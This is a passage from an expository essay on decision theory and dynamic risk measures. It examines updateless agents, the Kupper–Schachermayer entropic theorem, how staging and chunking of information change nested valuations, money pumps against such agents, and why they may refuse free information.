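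The algorithm also needs a rule for whose beliefs to use, since versions of the agent that have seen different things may disagree about what an action will achieve. To estimate an action's effects on branches that did not happen, it uses the beliefs of the latest version that did not yet know which branch it would be in. In Garrabrant's example, that would be the agent just before it learned b, as long as b is plannable. But Diffractor describes the assumptions behind the result as concerningly strong, and could not use a logical inductor directly in the algorithm.

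*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time, which it calls *tiling*. An agent that wants to replace its own decision procedure, as Garrabrant's does, fails to tile. Earlier research concentrated on agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, and ran into obstacles from Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. *Understanding Trust* instead considers agents that maximise expected utility, and sketches basic tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

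Other researchers doubt that full updatelessness is desirable. According to the topic page on open-minded updatelessness, UDT does well in clearly defined problems to which its prior assigns high probability, but in some senses it does not learn. The open-minded version would let the agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) argues that a fully satisfactory implementation is unlikely to exist. He adds in a reply there that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they could be stuck with bad priors or fail to coordinate with one another.

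The choice of a rule for mathematical uncertainty is also unsettled. One commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* wrote a 2009 post about the axiom that helped lead to UDT. The commenter recalls that the first account of UDT used expected utility for mathematical uncertainty only as a placeholder, and says the problem is still open as far as they know.

### The contingencies an agent envisages

Hill keeps the stages but thinks the agent's own view of the future should determine them. In his view, an agent's plans need to agree with its later preferences only in the situations it actually envisages, which may differ from those in the decision tree a theorist finds convenient.

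His example is an investor in a company that is testing a drug. She knows that the drug has a one-third chance of regular performance, but knows nothing about how the other two-thirds divides between good and bad. Each of four assets pays 10 million dollars in some cases and nothing in the others:

| Asset | Pays if the performance is |
|---|---|
| f₁ | regular or bad |
| g₁ | good or bad |
| f₂ | regular |
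| g₂ | good |

The investor judges each asset by its worst-case chance of paying. She prefers g₁, which has a two-thirds chance, to f₁, whose chance could be as low as one-third. She also prefers f₂, which has a one-third chance, to g₂, whose chance could be zero.

The standard argument against her assumes that the company will report only whether the performance is bad. If it is not bad, f₁ and f₂ both pay for regular performance, and g₁ and g₂ both pay for good performance, so consequentialism requires her to prefer f₁ to g₁ exactly when she prefers f₂ to g₂. If the performance is bad, the choice within each pair makes no difference. Dynamic consistency then requires her to rank both pairs the same way before the report, but she does not.

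Hill replies that the investor in the story is never told what the company will report. She may think it could say "bad", say "not bad", or say nothing. After "not bad" she would prefer f₁ to g₁, but after silence she would still prefer g₁. Since these later preferences disagree, consistency does not require her to hold either one at the start. Hill constructs beliefs for her that satisfy his version of the principle and still produce her original preferences. For example, she might give silence a probability of two-thirds and the report "bad" a probability between 1/12 and 1/6.

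The critic can insist that the investor knows she will hear only "bad" or "not bad". Hill proves that if she knows this and is dynamically consistent in his sense, her set of models must be rectangular for that pair of reports. A rectangular set cannot produce her original preferences, so those preferences show that she does not believe she is facing the critic's tree. On this view, an analyst who finds that someone's models are not rectangular should check the tree before accusing the person of inconsistency.

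Hill uses the same idea to explain why such an agent might turn down free information. Hill shows that an investor who expected to learn whether the performance was regular may accept a new report in every case if it would add to that information. She may reasonably refuse the report if she thinks it would replace the one she expected. Choosing to receive information can change what she expects to learn, so she has to value each option using the beliefs she would have after choosing it.

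Hill's results concern agents with sets of models and only two periods, but his point also bears on the two-coin gamble. A nested agent might think the next message is equally likely to show both coins or only the first. The next stage then has a value of 0 with probability three-eighths, 1 with probability one half, and 2 with probability one-eighth. The value of the gamble is the average of the worst half, which is 0.25.

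The reply to Hill is that this makes the stages depend on the agent's model. Two robots with identical sensors, watching the same coins, could have different stages because their programs contain different forecasts of when messages will arrive. Correcting one robot's forecast would change the value of the gamble even if its beliefs about the coins stayed the same. Hill's version of consistency also does little to protect an agent whose model is wrong. He applies it to the preferences a decision maker expects to have, and says that someone whose later preferences turn out differently may not be irrational, though perhaps still foolish. A robot that expects to learn both results at once will turn down a sure 0.3 in favor of the gamble. If it then learns only that one coin shows tails, it would take the 0.3 without breaking any rule that Hill would hold it to.

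Policies also depend on the agent's model, because an agent can only plan responses to observations it represents. If a policy-level agent leaves an observation out of its model, the only effect may be that it misses a chance to react. A nested agent that does the same will also value a gamble differently even when it has nothing to decide in it.

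## When a change of stages changes the value

In the two-coin gamble, the worst-half average gave two values to the same set of final probabilities. A better-designed recursive rule might avoid this and still differ from expected utility. Mathematicians have largely settled whether such a rule exists, and the answer depends on what the rule must ignore.

### From indifference to independence

Suppose that an agent folds back, and that it gives a gamble the same value under every staging. Write c(p) for its certainty equivalent for lottery p, and suppose it prefers p to q. Now let a first stage lead to p with probability λ and to some third lottery r otherwise. Folding back replaces p with c(p) and r with c(r). Learning everything in one stage has to give the same value, so

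c(λp + (1 − λ)r) = c( c(p) with probability λ; c(r) with probability 1 − λ )

The same equation holds with q in place of p. The two right-hand sides then differ only in one prize, which is c(p) in the first and c(q) in the second, and c(p) is larger. If improving a prize always makes a lottery better for the agent, it must therefore prefer the mixture that contains p. This is the independence axiom, which together with continuity implies expected utility. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) derive the equation as a step in a longer proof in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*.

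An agent that values every gamble at its worst possible outcome satisfies the equation without maximising expected utility. Stages make no difference to its valuations, because the worst of several worst cases is the worst case overall. The last step of the argument does not apply to this agent, because it ignores improvements to any prize but the worst.

The argument applies only to agents that fold back and whose values are the same under every staging. The policy-level agents of the previous section don't fold back, and nested agents' values can change with the staging.

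### The Kupper–Schachermayer theorem

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove a sharper result about risk measures, which express the danger of a financial position as a sum of money. With the sign reversed, so that higher is better, their conditions are:

- *Normalisation and monotonicity*: a gamble that always pays 0 is worth 0, and raising some outcomes never lowers the value.
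- *Cash invariance*: adding a sure amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the value.
- *Relevance*: a gamble that sometimes loses a fixed amount and otherwise pays 0 has a negative value, however small the chance of losing.
- *Law invariance*: the value at the start depends only on the probabilities of the final outcomes.
- *Time consistency*: the agent has a valuation at each later stage, and replacing the gamble with those later values leaves its value at the start unchanged.

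Cash invariance also applies at later stages to amounts the agent knows by then. Together with monotonicity, this ensures that a later valuation depends only on what can still happen.

The only rules that meet all these conditions are the *entropic* ones. At the start, they take the form

V(X) = −(1/γ) ln E[exp(−γX)]

where X is the final outcome and γ measures caution. Later valuations use the same formula with the probabilities the agent has by then. As γ approaches 0 the value approaches the mean, and as γ grows without limit it approaches the worst case. A negative γ describes an agent that likes risk. Acciaio and Penner (2009), in *Dynamic risk measures*, obtain the same formula for positive γ from the utility function 1 − exp(−γx). The value is the largest sum one could take away from the gamble without making its expected utility negative.

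The stages don't change an entropic agent's value, because each stage ends by taking a logarithm and the preceding stage begins by undoing it. This leaves a single expectation of exp(−γX). Under the worst-half average, the gamble on the coin and the spinner was worth 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on the stages. An entropic agent with γ = 1 values it at 1.11 whether it sees the coin first, the spinner first or both at once. When it sees the coin first, for example, it values the gamble at 1.05 after heads and 1.17 after tails, and folding back gives 1.11.

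The theorem resembles Hammond's result about decision trees from the first section. Law invariance corresponds to reduction, and the requirement that later valuations depend only on what can still happen corresponds to consequentialism. The worst-half average violates only time consistency if the agent computes it once on the final distribution, and only law invariance if the agent nests it.

Cash invariance accounts for the exponential. Without it, and with strict monotonicity and some continuity in place of relevance, Kupper and Schachermayer find that the value must be

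V(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)])

for some continuous, strictly increasing utility function u. This is the certainty equivalent of ordinary expected utility. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth is therefore as indifferent to stages as an entropic agent. It isn't entropic because its attitude to a bet depends on how rich it is. Cash invariance rules that out, and only linear and exponential utility functions remain.

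The proof shows how little freedom a law-invariant agent has. It starts with a coin flip that wins or loses a small amount ε, plus whatever sure compensation makes the flip worth 0 to the agent. The agent then faces this compensated flip many times. By cash invariance, each flip is worth 0 whatever the running total, so the whole sequence is worth the starting total. This holds even if the decision to stop depends on the results so far.

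For almost any gamble, some starting point and stopping rule give the final total nearly the same distribution as the gamble. By law invariance, the gamble is then worth about as much as the starting point. An entropic agent that asked for the same compensation for tiny coin flips would arrive at the same starting point, so the agent's attitude to those flips determines its attitude to all other gambles. Kupper and Schachermayer treat the limiting cases, including the worst-case rule, separately.

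The theorem also assumes that every stage brings fresh randomness, in effect a new random number between 0 and 1, and that the agent can value any bounded gamble built from these numbers. An agent that only ever faced one small tree could meet the conditions on that tree without being entropic, but this exception hardly applies to a general-purpose agent.

Relaxing time consistency allows slightly more rules. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (Bielecki, Cialenco and Pitera, 2016) describes a weaker requirement, studied by Stefan Weber, that concerns only whether the agent accepts a position. If the agent is sure to accept a position tomorrow, it should accept it today, and likewise for rejection. According to Kupper and Schachermayer, Weber found that a law-invariant convex rule that meets this requirement must be a *shortfall* risk measure, which is the smallest sum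 that brings an expected penalty for losses below a fixed limit. The agent may then use penalties other than the exponential, but it still accepts or rejects positions based on an expectation.

### Depending on how the outcome is revealed

The original proof uses infinitely many stages, but Beiglböck and colleagues prove that two are enough. Their proof derives an expected-utility form from the equation above, except in the worst-case limit, and then uses cash invariance to show that the utility function must be linear or exponential. It doesn't assume that the agent is risk-averse. A designer who wants law invariance and time consistency therefore can't avoid the entropic family by keeping the number of stages small, unless there is only one.

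They then replace law invariance with a weaker condition, *adapted law invariance*, under which the value may depend on both the distribution of final outcomes and the way information about them arrives. They describe both using distributions of distributions. If one of the two coins appears at each of two dates, then at the first date the agent has an even chance of facing either an even lottery between 0 and 1 or an even lottery between 1 and 2. If both coins appear at the second date, the agent is certain at the first date to face the full lottery over 0, 1 and 2. The two cases have the same final distribution but different *adapted laws*.

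Assume relevance, time consistency and a mild continuity condition. Beiglböck and colleagues show that a rule is then adapted-law invariant exactly when it has the form

Vₜ = ρₜ(the distribution of Vₜ₊₁, given what the agent knows at t)

where each ρₜ is a law-invariant rule for one-stage gambles. This is recursive evaluation again, with an almost free choice of rule at each stage. The agent could use the worst-half average throughout, or use it at odd-numbered stages and the mean at even-numbered ones.

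A rule is *coherent* if doubling the stakes doubles the value and combining two gambles is never worse than holding them separately. Even the coherent rules form a large family, because each ρₜ can be any weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, or the lowest of several such averages. The corresponding entropic family has only two coherent members, the mean and the worst case.

Beiglböck and colleagues illustrate the difference between law invariance and adapted law invariance with two payoffs that have the same distribution, one revealed at the first of two dates and the other at the second. Only law invariance requires the payoffs to have equal value. An agent that uses the same ρ at both dates is indifferent to this delay. But if the agent uses the worst-half average at the first date and the mean at the second, a fair coin flip that pays 1 or nothing is worth 0 when the agent sees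 the result at the first date and 0.5 when it sees the result at the second.

Chunking can change the value even when every ρ is the same, as in the example of the two coins. Adding an empty stage, at which the agent learns nothing, does not change the value, because the agent already knows the value at the next stage and the value of a known amount is that amount.

Real agents usually receive rewards along the way. Beiglböck and colleagues extend their result to streams of payments, as long as all amounts are in discounted units. If a known payment always counts at its discounted amount, the agent can value the stream by adding up the payments and valuing the total. The timing of the payments then matters only through what the agent learns from them.

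The usual recursion in reinforcement learning discounts the later value rather than the payment, and this can make the entropic rule's result depend on the stage at which uncertainty resolves, which it otherwise would not. Suppose a coin determines whether the agent receives 1 or nothing in the second cycle, with a discount factor of 0.9 and γ = 1. If the agent sees the coin in the first cycle, it applies the entropic rule to a lottery between 0 and 0.9, and the value is 0.352. If it sees the coin in the second cycle, it applies the rule to a lottery between 0 and 1 and discounts the result, and the value is 0.342. A designer can remove the difference by discounting the payments before applying the rule.

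### Whether the staging is real

Both conditions express the idea that a value should not depend on incidental details of the mathematical model. Two random quantities with the same distribution may be defined on different probability spaces, and Beiglböck and colleagues regard any difference that the distribution does not record as a feature of the space. They accept this argument for a single stage. For several stages, they think it supports adapted law invariance, because the model also describes when information arrives.

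Under law invariance, the value depends only on the distribution of final outcomes, not on the stages in which the uncertainty resolves. This is reasonable if the agent has no choice to make before the end. The anxious student cares about hearing marks one at a time because each piece of news is an experience, but it is harder to find a reason for a warehouse robot to care. A defender of nested values can reply that after the first result the agent will be in a different position, with a different value for what lies ahead, and that the value at the start should agree with those later values.

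Adapted law invariance suits someone who accepts that reply. It makes the value independent of labelling, so two engineers who number the same possible worlds differently, or simulate the same signals with different random number generators, get the same value. The value can still change under re-description, because representing the two coins under one cup as successive nodes changes the adapted law. The condition is therefore useful only after someone has established what the agent learns and when.

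### How fast the cost can grow

Consider a gamble that consists of n fair steps, each of which adds or subtracts 1/√n. The steps are independent, so the total has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every n. Suppose a nested agent values each step at 0.6 times the worse result plus 0.4 times the better one. A step is then worth

0.6 × (−1/√n) + 0.4 × (1/√n) = −0.2/√n

This rule is cash invariant, so the agent can carry the value of the remaining steps back unchanged through every earlier stage. The values of the n steps add up to −0.2√n, so the gamble is worth −2 with 100 steps and −20 with 10,000.

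The agent would therefore give up 20 to avoid a gamble whose standard deviation is 1. The chance of losing that much over the 10,000 steps is less than one in 10⁸⁶. A sensor that reports 50 times a second produces 10,000 readings in 200 seconds.

On a single fair step, the 0.6 and 0.4 weights give the same value as a standard rule called the *mean semi-deviation*. This rule takes the mean and subtracts a multiple, here 0.4, of the average shortfall below it, counting outcomes above the mean as a shortfall of 0. The rule also applies to distributions with many outcomes, so it can value the whole gamble in one stage. That value is about −0.16 for both 100 steps and 10,000. If the agent sees the 10,000 steps in blocks of 100, the nested value is about −1.6.

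| Number of steps | One stage, semi-deviation | Nested, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Nested, entropic with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.2 | −0.43 |
| 100 | −0.16 | −2 | −0.50 |
| 10,000 | −0.16 | −20 | −0.50 |

The entropic values change slightly down the table because the distribution of the total changes from a single coin flip to something close to a bell curve. For any given number of steps, the entropic value is the same whether the uncertainty resolves in one stage or in many.

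The two nested rules behave differently because they penalize small risks differently. For a small step, the entropic rule subtracts about γ/2 times the variance. Each step has variance 1/n, so the n penalties add up to about γ/2. The other rule subtracts an amount proportional to the step's size, 1/√n, which is also its standard deviation, so its total penalty grows in proportion to √n. The same happens with any rule whose penalty doubles when the stakes double, unless it doesn't penalize such steps at all. The nested worst-half average subtracts the full 1/√n for each step, so it values the total at −10 for 100 steps and −100 for 10,000, which is the worst possible result in each case.

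One can also describe the growth as an increase in caution. To lower the gamble's value as much as the 0.6 and 0.4 weights do, an entropic agent would need a γ of about 4 with 100 steps and about 41 with 10,000. A designer who kept the weights but installed a faster sensor would be building a much more cautious agent.

### Making each step less cautious

The growth disappears if the weights move towards one half as the steps get smaller. With weights of 0.5 + 0.1/√n on the worse result and 0.5 − 0.1/√n on the better one, each step lowers the value by 0.2/n, so the total is −0.2 for every n. A single step has the original weights of 0.6 and 0.4, while each of 10,000 steps has weights of 0.501 and 0.499.

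This also works for many other rules. Stadje (2010), in *Extending dynamic convex risk measures from discrete time to continuous time*, rescales a one-period risk measure and applies it at every step of a random walk. As the steps shrink, the walk approaches Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement, and under suitable conditions the nested values approach a continuous-time risk measure. The theorem covers the mean semi-deviation, CVaR and several others.

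Pichler and Schlotter (2021), in *Quantification of Risk in Classical Models of Finance*, explain why rescaling is necessary in a standard model of share prices. At each step the price goes up or down by a fixed factor. Applying the mean semi-deviation is equivalent to lowering the probability of a rise from p to

p(1 − β(1 − p))

where β is the multiple of the shortfall. With p near one half and β = 0.4, the adjusted probability is about 0.4. If β stays fixed while the steps shrink, the adjusted probability stays near 0.4 and the model has no sensible limit. Multiplying β by the square root of the step length brings the probability back towards one half at the right rate.

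Pichler and Schlotter call a family of coherent rules *divisible* if its charges satisfy a general bound and its charge for normally distributed noise over a short time Δt is approximately s × Δt, for some number s. In the limit, the agent pays a continuous charge of s times the volatility of its position. They compare this to a share that pays a steady dividend. They want decisions not to depend on how often someone trades.

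A surprising consequence is that s is the only thing about the original rule that survives. The *expectile* offers a check. For losses, the expectile at level α is the number x that solves

α E[(X − x)₊] = (1 − α) E[(x − X)₊]

where the subscript + means that negative amounts count as 0. At α = 0.5 this is the mean. An expectile also minimises an average squared error that weights errors above and below it differently, which makes it convenient for software that learns by reducing an error. On a fair step, the expectile at 0.6 gives the same 0.6 and 0.4 weights as before.

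*Expectiles In Risk Averse Stochastic Programming and Dynamic Optimization* (Lakshmanan and Pichler, 2023) approximates the expectile of normal noise. With this approximation, if α is set to 0.5 + 0.1/√n, the total charge over n normal steps with a total variance of 1 approaches 0.16 as n grows. Pichler and Schlotter's formula for the semi-deviation, rescaled in the same way, gives the same limit. The two rules differ quite a lot on a skewed gamble, but the difference vanishes when all the uncertainty arrives in tiny normal steps.

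The charge was 0.2 with coin flips but is 0.16 with normal steps. The semi-deviation formula in Stadje's (2010) slides on the convergence theorem, *Extending Time-consistent Convex Risk Measures from Discrete to Continuous Time*, also gives 0.2, because that approach builds continuous noise from coin flips. So rescaling makes the value converge, but the limit depends on the distribution of the small steps.

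Using coin flips can also make the designer's different settings give the same result. In Stadje's limit with one source of noise, CVaR at 10 per cent and CVaR at 40 per cent give the same risk penalty, because the worst tenth and the worst two-fifths of a fair coin flip's distribution both consist entirely of losing.

The entropic measure and the variance extend to continuous time without rescaling, because a charge proportional to variance needs none. The same is true of the certainty equivalent of any smooth utility function, since its charge for a small fair gamble is also roughly proportional to variance. Semi-deviations, CVaR and expectiles have continuous-time versions too, once a designer rescales them. The claim that only the entropic measure and the variance extend "naturally" is therefore defensible only if "naturally" means that no parameter changes with the step length, and even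 then it depends on the noise.

### Sudden news

Some uncertainty resolves in rare jumps rather than in the many small steps of Brownian motion. Madan, Pistorius and Stadje (2013), in *On dynamic spectral risk measures, a limit theorem and optimal portfolio allocation*, prove a limit theorem for noise with such jumps. They nest *spectral* risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, and rescale the way these distort probabilities. The limit retains two functions, one for each direction of distortion, so it preserves more of the original rule than the limit with Brownian noise does.

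One of their examples is a payment of 1 if no jump above a certain size occurs before time T. If such jumps arrive at a rate ν, the expected payment is exp(−νT). The limiting rule values it at

exp(−(ν + Γ(ν))T)

where Γ is one of the two functions. The agent values the payment as if dangerous jumps came more often than they do. With a rate of 0.1, an added rate of 0.05 and T = 1, the value is 0.86 instead of 0.90.

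Madan and colleagues argue that rescaling is needed with jumps as well, but some rules work without it in simple cases. Suppose a component has a 0.1/n chance of failing at each of n checks, and the agent gets 1 if it survives them all. The nested worst-half average doubles the chance of failure at every check, so the gamble is worth 0.80 with one check and about 0.82 with a hundred or a million.

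This helps explain why the value of the gamble on a long proof, in the section on computations, fell from 0.98 to 0 when the agent's confidence moved one point at a time over 99 steps. If an error would instead show up suddenly, and was equally likely at each step, the gamble would still be worth about 0.98. Both cases have 99 steps, so the agent's caution depends on whether bad news comes gradually or all at once.

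### Tokens and computations

The argument for independence applies directly to tokens and computations, since it does not depend on time or on what resolves the uncertainty. It requires only that the agent assign probabilities to the possible results, fold back, and be able to face a wide enough range of gambles. The limit theorems do not carry over in the same way. Stadje assumes a random walk that approaches Brownian motion, Pichler and Schlotter assume *Itô diffusions* (processes driven by Brownian motion), and Madan and colleagues assume jumps that arrive at a steady average rate. All of them adjust the rule according to the time a step takes.

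A token has no length of this kind. One could count tokens instead, but some resolve far more uncertainty than others. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens, and the payoff has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If each token adds or subtracts 0.1, weights of 0.51 and 0.49 give a total charge of 0.2. If a single token, perhaps a "yes" or a "no", decides whether the payoff is 1 or −1, the same weights give a charge of 0.02. For an entropic agent with γ = 1, the charges would be 0.50 and 0.43 respectively.

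Text also has a smallest useful unit, the bit, so a theorem about ever smaller steps describes tokens only approximately. The practical problem is to compare two particular tokenizers, which would require knowing how each spreads the uncertainty over its tokens.

Computations fit the assumptions of the limit theorems less closely. Steps of a calculation that take equal time may change the agent's confidence by very different amounts, as when a proof check runs for an hour without finding a problem and then finds a contradiction. The theorems also require exact probabilities, which logical inductors may not provide, and a fixed filtration, which programs that discard their results may not provide.

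## Whether an agent can be exploited by changing its stages

An agent whose values depend on its stages can put two prices on the same gamble, and a trader may be able to profit from the difference. Suppose the agent owns the gamble on two coins, folds back, and uses the worst-half average. When a trader describes the gamble as one coin followed by the other, the agent values it at 0 and sells it for 0.1. The trader then describes both coins as a single event, so the agent values the gamble at 0.5 and buys it back for 0.4. The agent ends up with the same gamble and 0.3 less than it started with. The trader takes no risk, provided he resells before the coins land.

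Philosophers call a series of trades like this a *money pump*. In the LessWrong post *There are no coherence theorems*, EJT sets a fairly strict standard for money pumps. The trades must leave the agent worse off in something it cares about, with no gain elsewhere, and they must work on an agent that knows the whole series of offers beforehand. Whether the two-coin trades meet this standard depends on what the trader changes between trades.

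### The trades under each kind of re-staging

Suppose first that the trader only re-describes the gamble, as with the two coins under one cup. An agent that folds back whatever tree it receives loses 0.3, and the agent will lose another 0.3 if the trader goes back to his first drawing. The trader doesn't have to lie, because both drawings give the right probabilities. He can also keep the number of nodes the same. With the coin and the spinner, he can draw the spinner first and buy the gamble from the agent for 0.6, then draw the coin first and sell it back for 0.9.

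But the agent loses only because it adopts the trader's tree. If it draws its own tree from what it expects to observe, it puts both coins in one stage, values the gamble at 0.5, and refuses to sell for 0.1. It would also decline if it knew of both trades in advance and stuck to one tree, because on any single tree the two trades together leave it with the same gamble and 0.3 less. Adopting another party's tree could still matter in practice, since a purchasing program that builds its model of an offer from the seller's message lets the seller choose the stages.

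Chunking is harder to judge. Suppose the trader controls when the agent sees the coins and plans to show them one at a time. After buying the gamble, he promises to keep the first coin covered until the second has landed, and sells the gamble back on those terms. Across the two trades, the agent has paid 0.3 and replaced a gamble worth 0 to it with one worth 0.5. By its own valuation it has gained 0.2, and it would make both trades even if it had known about them from the start. The trader can't simply repeat them, because the agent would now demand 0.5 to go back to seeing the coins one at a time.

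However, he can threaten to uncover the first coin. After taking 0.1 to keep it covered, he can ask for another 0.1 an hour later. Past payments don't lower what the agent is willing to pay, because uncovering the coin would still reduce the gamble's value by 0.5. An agent that foresees the repeated demands may refuse the first one, but an agent that doesn't could pay more in total than the gamble could ever return. The threat is only to change what the agent knows in the meantime, whereas most threats put a payment or possession at risk.

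A trader cannot exploit a time-neutral agent like Segal's by delaying results, but he could charge a Kreps–Porteus agent for early results that it cannot use.

### Loss or purchase

The critic argues that the agent is irrational because, however the coins land, it ends up with 0.3 less than if it had refused both trades. A sure loss with no compensation is among the clearest signs of irrationality in decision theory. The agent may reply that it paid for a better way of learning the result, but that way is better only by its own valuation. If that defence always worked, no money pump would show that an agent is irrational. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could pay for one exchange after another, and it too would get what it preferred each time.

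The critic also argues that when a purchasing program pays 0.3 to have its coins revealed together, its owner bears the cost and gets nothing in return, unless the owner cares how the program's uncertainty resolves.

Defenders reply that the way uncertainty resolves can be part of what someone chooses. Bradley and Stefánsson argue this in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* with an example from the economist Peter Diamond. Someone has a single good to give to either Robbie or Bobbie, and no reason to favour one over the other. Many people would rather toss a coin than pick, even though they could have picked either outcome directly. Bradley and Stefánsson explain this by supposing that a 50% chance of getting the good is worth more than half as much as getting it for certain.

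A person who wants to be fair in this way should avoid learning how the coin landed before deciding who gets the good on heads and who gets it on tails. Once the person knows the result, the coin can no longer give both people a chance at the good. So we should expect someone who values chances like this to avoid information, and Bradley and Stefánsson argue that citing this avoidance as evidence of irrationality begs the question.

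Bradley and Stefánsson also defend violations of reduction, using an example from Maurice Allais. In a draw from 100 tickets, many people prefer a bet that pays 5 million dollars on ten tickets to one that pays 1 million on those ten and one more. Now suppose they will first learn whether the draw is one of the 89 tickets that lose under either bet, and will choose a bet only if it isn't. The second bet is then certain to pay 1 million. Bradley and Stefánsson think that someone averse to risk or regret can reasonably plan to take the million here, while still preferring the 5 million bet when everything resolves at once. They make a similar point about agents with *rank-dependent* preferences, which weight outcomes by their position from worst to best. The worst-half average is a rule of this kind.

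This defends the people in the examples well, but it covers only part of what a nested agent does. In both examples the news arrives before a choice, and in Diamond's it would also defeat the purpose of the toss. In the plain two-coin gamble, the agent has nothing to decide after the first coin, and seeing that coin defeats no purpose except having a high recursive value. To justify paying 0.3 there, one has to claim that how the uncertainty is resolved matters for its own sake. For a program, that claim needs support from someone who wanted the program to have such a preference.

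### What a money pump assumes

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, try to build a money pump from as few assumptions as possible. They consider an agent that would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads than on an obscure proposition, such as the existence of extraterrestrial life, and would also rather bet against heads than against that proposition. Many models of caution about unknown probabilities allow this pair of preferences.

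Suppose this agent is about to learn whether "heads" and "life" match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If they match, a bet on heads pays exactly when a bet on life does, so the agent is indifferent between them, and likewise between the two bets against. If they don't match, a bet on heads pays exactly when a bet against life does, and a bet on life pays exactly when a bet against heads does. Preferring heads to life is then the same as preferring the bet against life to the bet against heads. So whichever answer the agent gets, it will lose at least one of its original preferences.

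Elga and Gustafsson call this a *preference reversal*. The agent prefers X to Y, but knows that it will find Y at least as good as X whatever it learns. The rest of their argument requires only a reversal. They don't discuss stages, but the two coins can produce a reversal. Let X be the two-coin gamble, and let Y pay 1.1 if the first coin shows heads and 0.1 if it shows tails. In a single stage, X is worth 0.5 and Y 0.1. After the first coin shows heads, X is worth 1 and Y 1.1. After it shows tails, X is worth 0 and Y 0.1.

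In the pump, the agent starts with X. It can pay 0.3 to have both coins revealed together, or it can see the first coin and then decide whether to exchange X for Y. It foresees that it would make the exchange whichever way the first coin lands, but at the start it values Y at only 0.1. X minus the fee is worth 0.2, so the agent pays. But it could have kept X without paying by seeing the first coin and then declining Y.

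A variant works against agents that don't look ahead. Such an agent starts with Y and an extra 0.1, together worth 0.2, and trades them for X, which is worth 0.5. After the first coin lands, it trades X for Y and ends up 0.1 poorer than if it had refused every trade.

The main pump relies on these premises:

- The agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and remain so as it learns.
- Once the agent has ruled out a state of the world, what would have happened there no longer affects its preferences.
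- For any option it prefers to another, some penalty is small enough to leave that preference in place.
- The agent knows what it will be offered and takes its own later choices into account.
- An option consists only of the outcome it yields in each state of the world, so it is the same option wherever it appears in the tree.

A resolute agent rejects the premise about ruled-out states, because it keeps to a plan that took those states into account. A nested agent accepts every premise except the last. To it, X is worth 0 with a look at the first coin and 0.5 without one. It pays the 0.3, as Elga and Gustafsson predict, but denies that it could have kept the same thing for free. The pump therefore won't persuade anyone who has already given up reduction, but it does show that a nested agent can't both accept reduction and call its payment sensible.

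Elga and Gustafsson are careful about inferring irrationality from exploitability. They grant that showing that agents without ambiguity-sensitive preferences escape such pumps would take a further argument, and that the many objections to the inference need answers.

EJT questions the first premise instead. An agent has a *preferential gap* between two options if it prefers neither, and would still prefer neither if one of them were slightly improved. Such an agent has incomplete preferences, whereas Johan Gustafsson's 2022 money pumps for independence and the other axioms assume completeness. EJT argues that an agent with gaps can protect itself by following a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If the agent has transitive preferences and foresight, this policy never forces it to act against a preference.

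A nested agent has no gaps, because it puts a number on every gamble. It could still adopt the policy and refuse to pay 0.4 for a gamble it had just sold for 0.1, but this would go against its own valuation, because it values the gamble at 0.5 when the offer comes. To apply the policy, it would also have to recognise the one-stage and two-stage gambles as the same option, which its valuation rule treats as different.

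### Refusing free information

The difference between stagings can also make an agent turn down free information. Suppose the agent may exchange the two-coin gamble for a sure 0.4 after the first coin lands. If it looks at the coin, it will keep the gamble after heads, when the gamble is worth 1, and exchange it after tails, when the gamble is worth 0. Before the coin lands, looking therefore gives it an even chance of 1 or 0.4, and the worst half of that is 0.4. If it doesn't look, it keeps the gamble and sees both coins together, which is worth 0.5. It will therefore pay up to 0.1 not to look. Without the exchange it would pay up to 0.5, so being able to use the information reduces the agent's aversion to it but doesn't remove it.

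One could excuse this as self-control. Judged in a single stage, looking and then exchanging after tails is worth 0.4, less than keeping the gamble. The agent knows that it would still make the exchange if it saw tails, so it avoids seeing the coin.

But the excuse doesn't cover every refusal. Suppose the agent uses the rule halfway between the mean and the worst-half average, and the sure amount is raised to 0.55. If the agent doesn't look, it values the gamble at 0.75. If it looks, its position will be worth 1.25 after heads and 0.55 after tails, which folds back to 0.725, so it prefers not to look. Yet the plan of looking and exchanging after tails gives 0.55 with probability 1/2, and 1 or 2 with probability 1/4 each. The same rule values that distribution at 0.79 in a single stage. Every expected-utility maximiser that is neutral or averse to risk would look. This agent would later do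 what the better plan requires, and it refuses the information only because looking adds a stage.

Peter Wakker's 1988 paper, *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, drew the general connection between nonexpected utility and aversion to information. Blackwell's theorem implies that a more informative signal is never worth less to an expected-utility maximiser. A 1990 paper by Ronald Hilton covers how the theorem fails under Mark Machina's generalisation of expected utility. Even if a nested agent ignores the signal's extra detail when it acts, its valuation must still include the extra stage.

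Bradley and Stefánsson accept some refusals of this kind. They cite Marciano Siniscalchi's remark that "information aversion" is a misleading name for them, because the agent avoids information only where it would get in the way of a goal. That describes the coin toss between Robbie and Bobbie well, but not the case with 0.55, where the information would help the agent reach a distribution of payoffs that its own rule ranks higher.

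If finished computations count as stages, an agent may refuse to think for the same reason. The long proof is worth 1 to the agent after a good report halfway through the check and 0 after a bad one. If the agent can abandon the proof at that point for a sure 0.4, the numbers match those for the coins. The gamble is worth 0.4 with the report and 0.5 without it, so the agent would give up as much as 0.1 to skip a progress report whose only practical use is to let it abandon a doubtful job.

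Refusing to compute is also more complicated than leaving a coin covered, because the program has to pass the halfway point to reach the verdict. It can only keep the partial result away from the routine that calculates values, which in effect alters its own stages. It also has to work out in advance which partial results would be bad for it to know, and working that out may change its confidence. Its refusal also doesn't stop a trader with a faster computer from finishing the first half of the check and offering, for a fee, not to send the result.

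### Experiments on reduction

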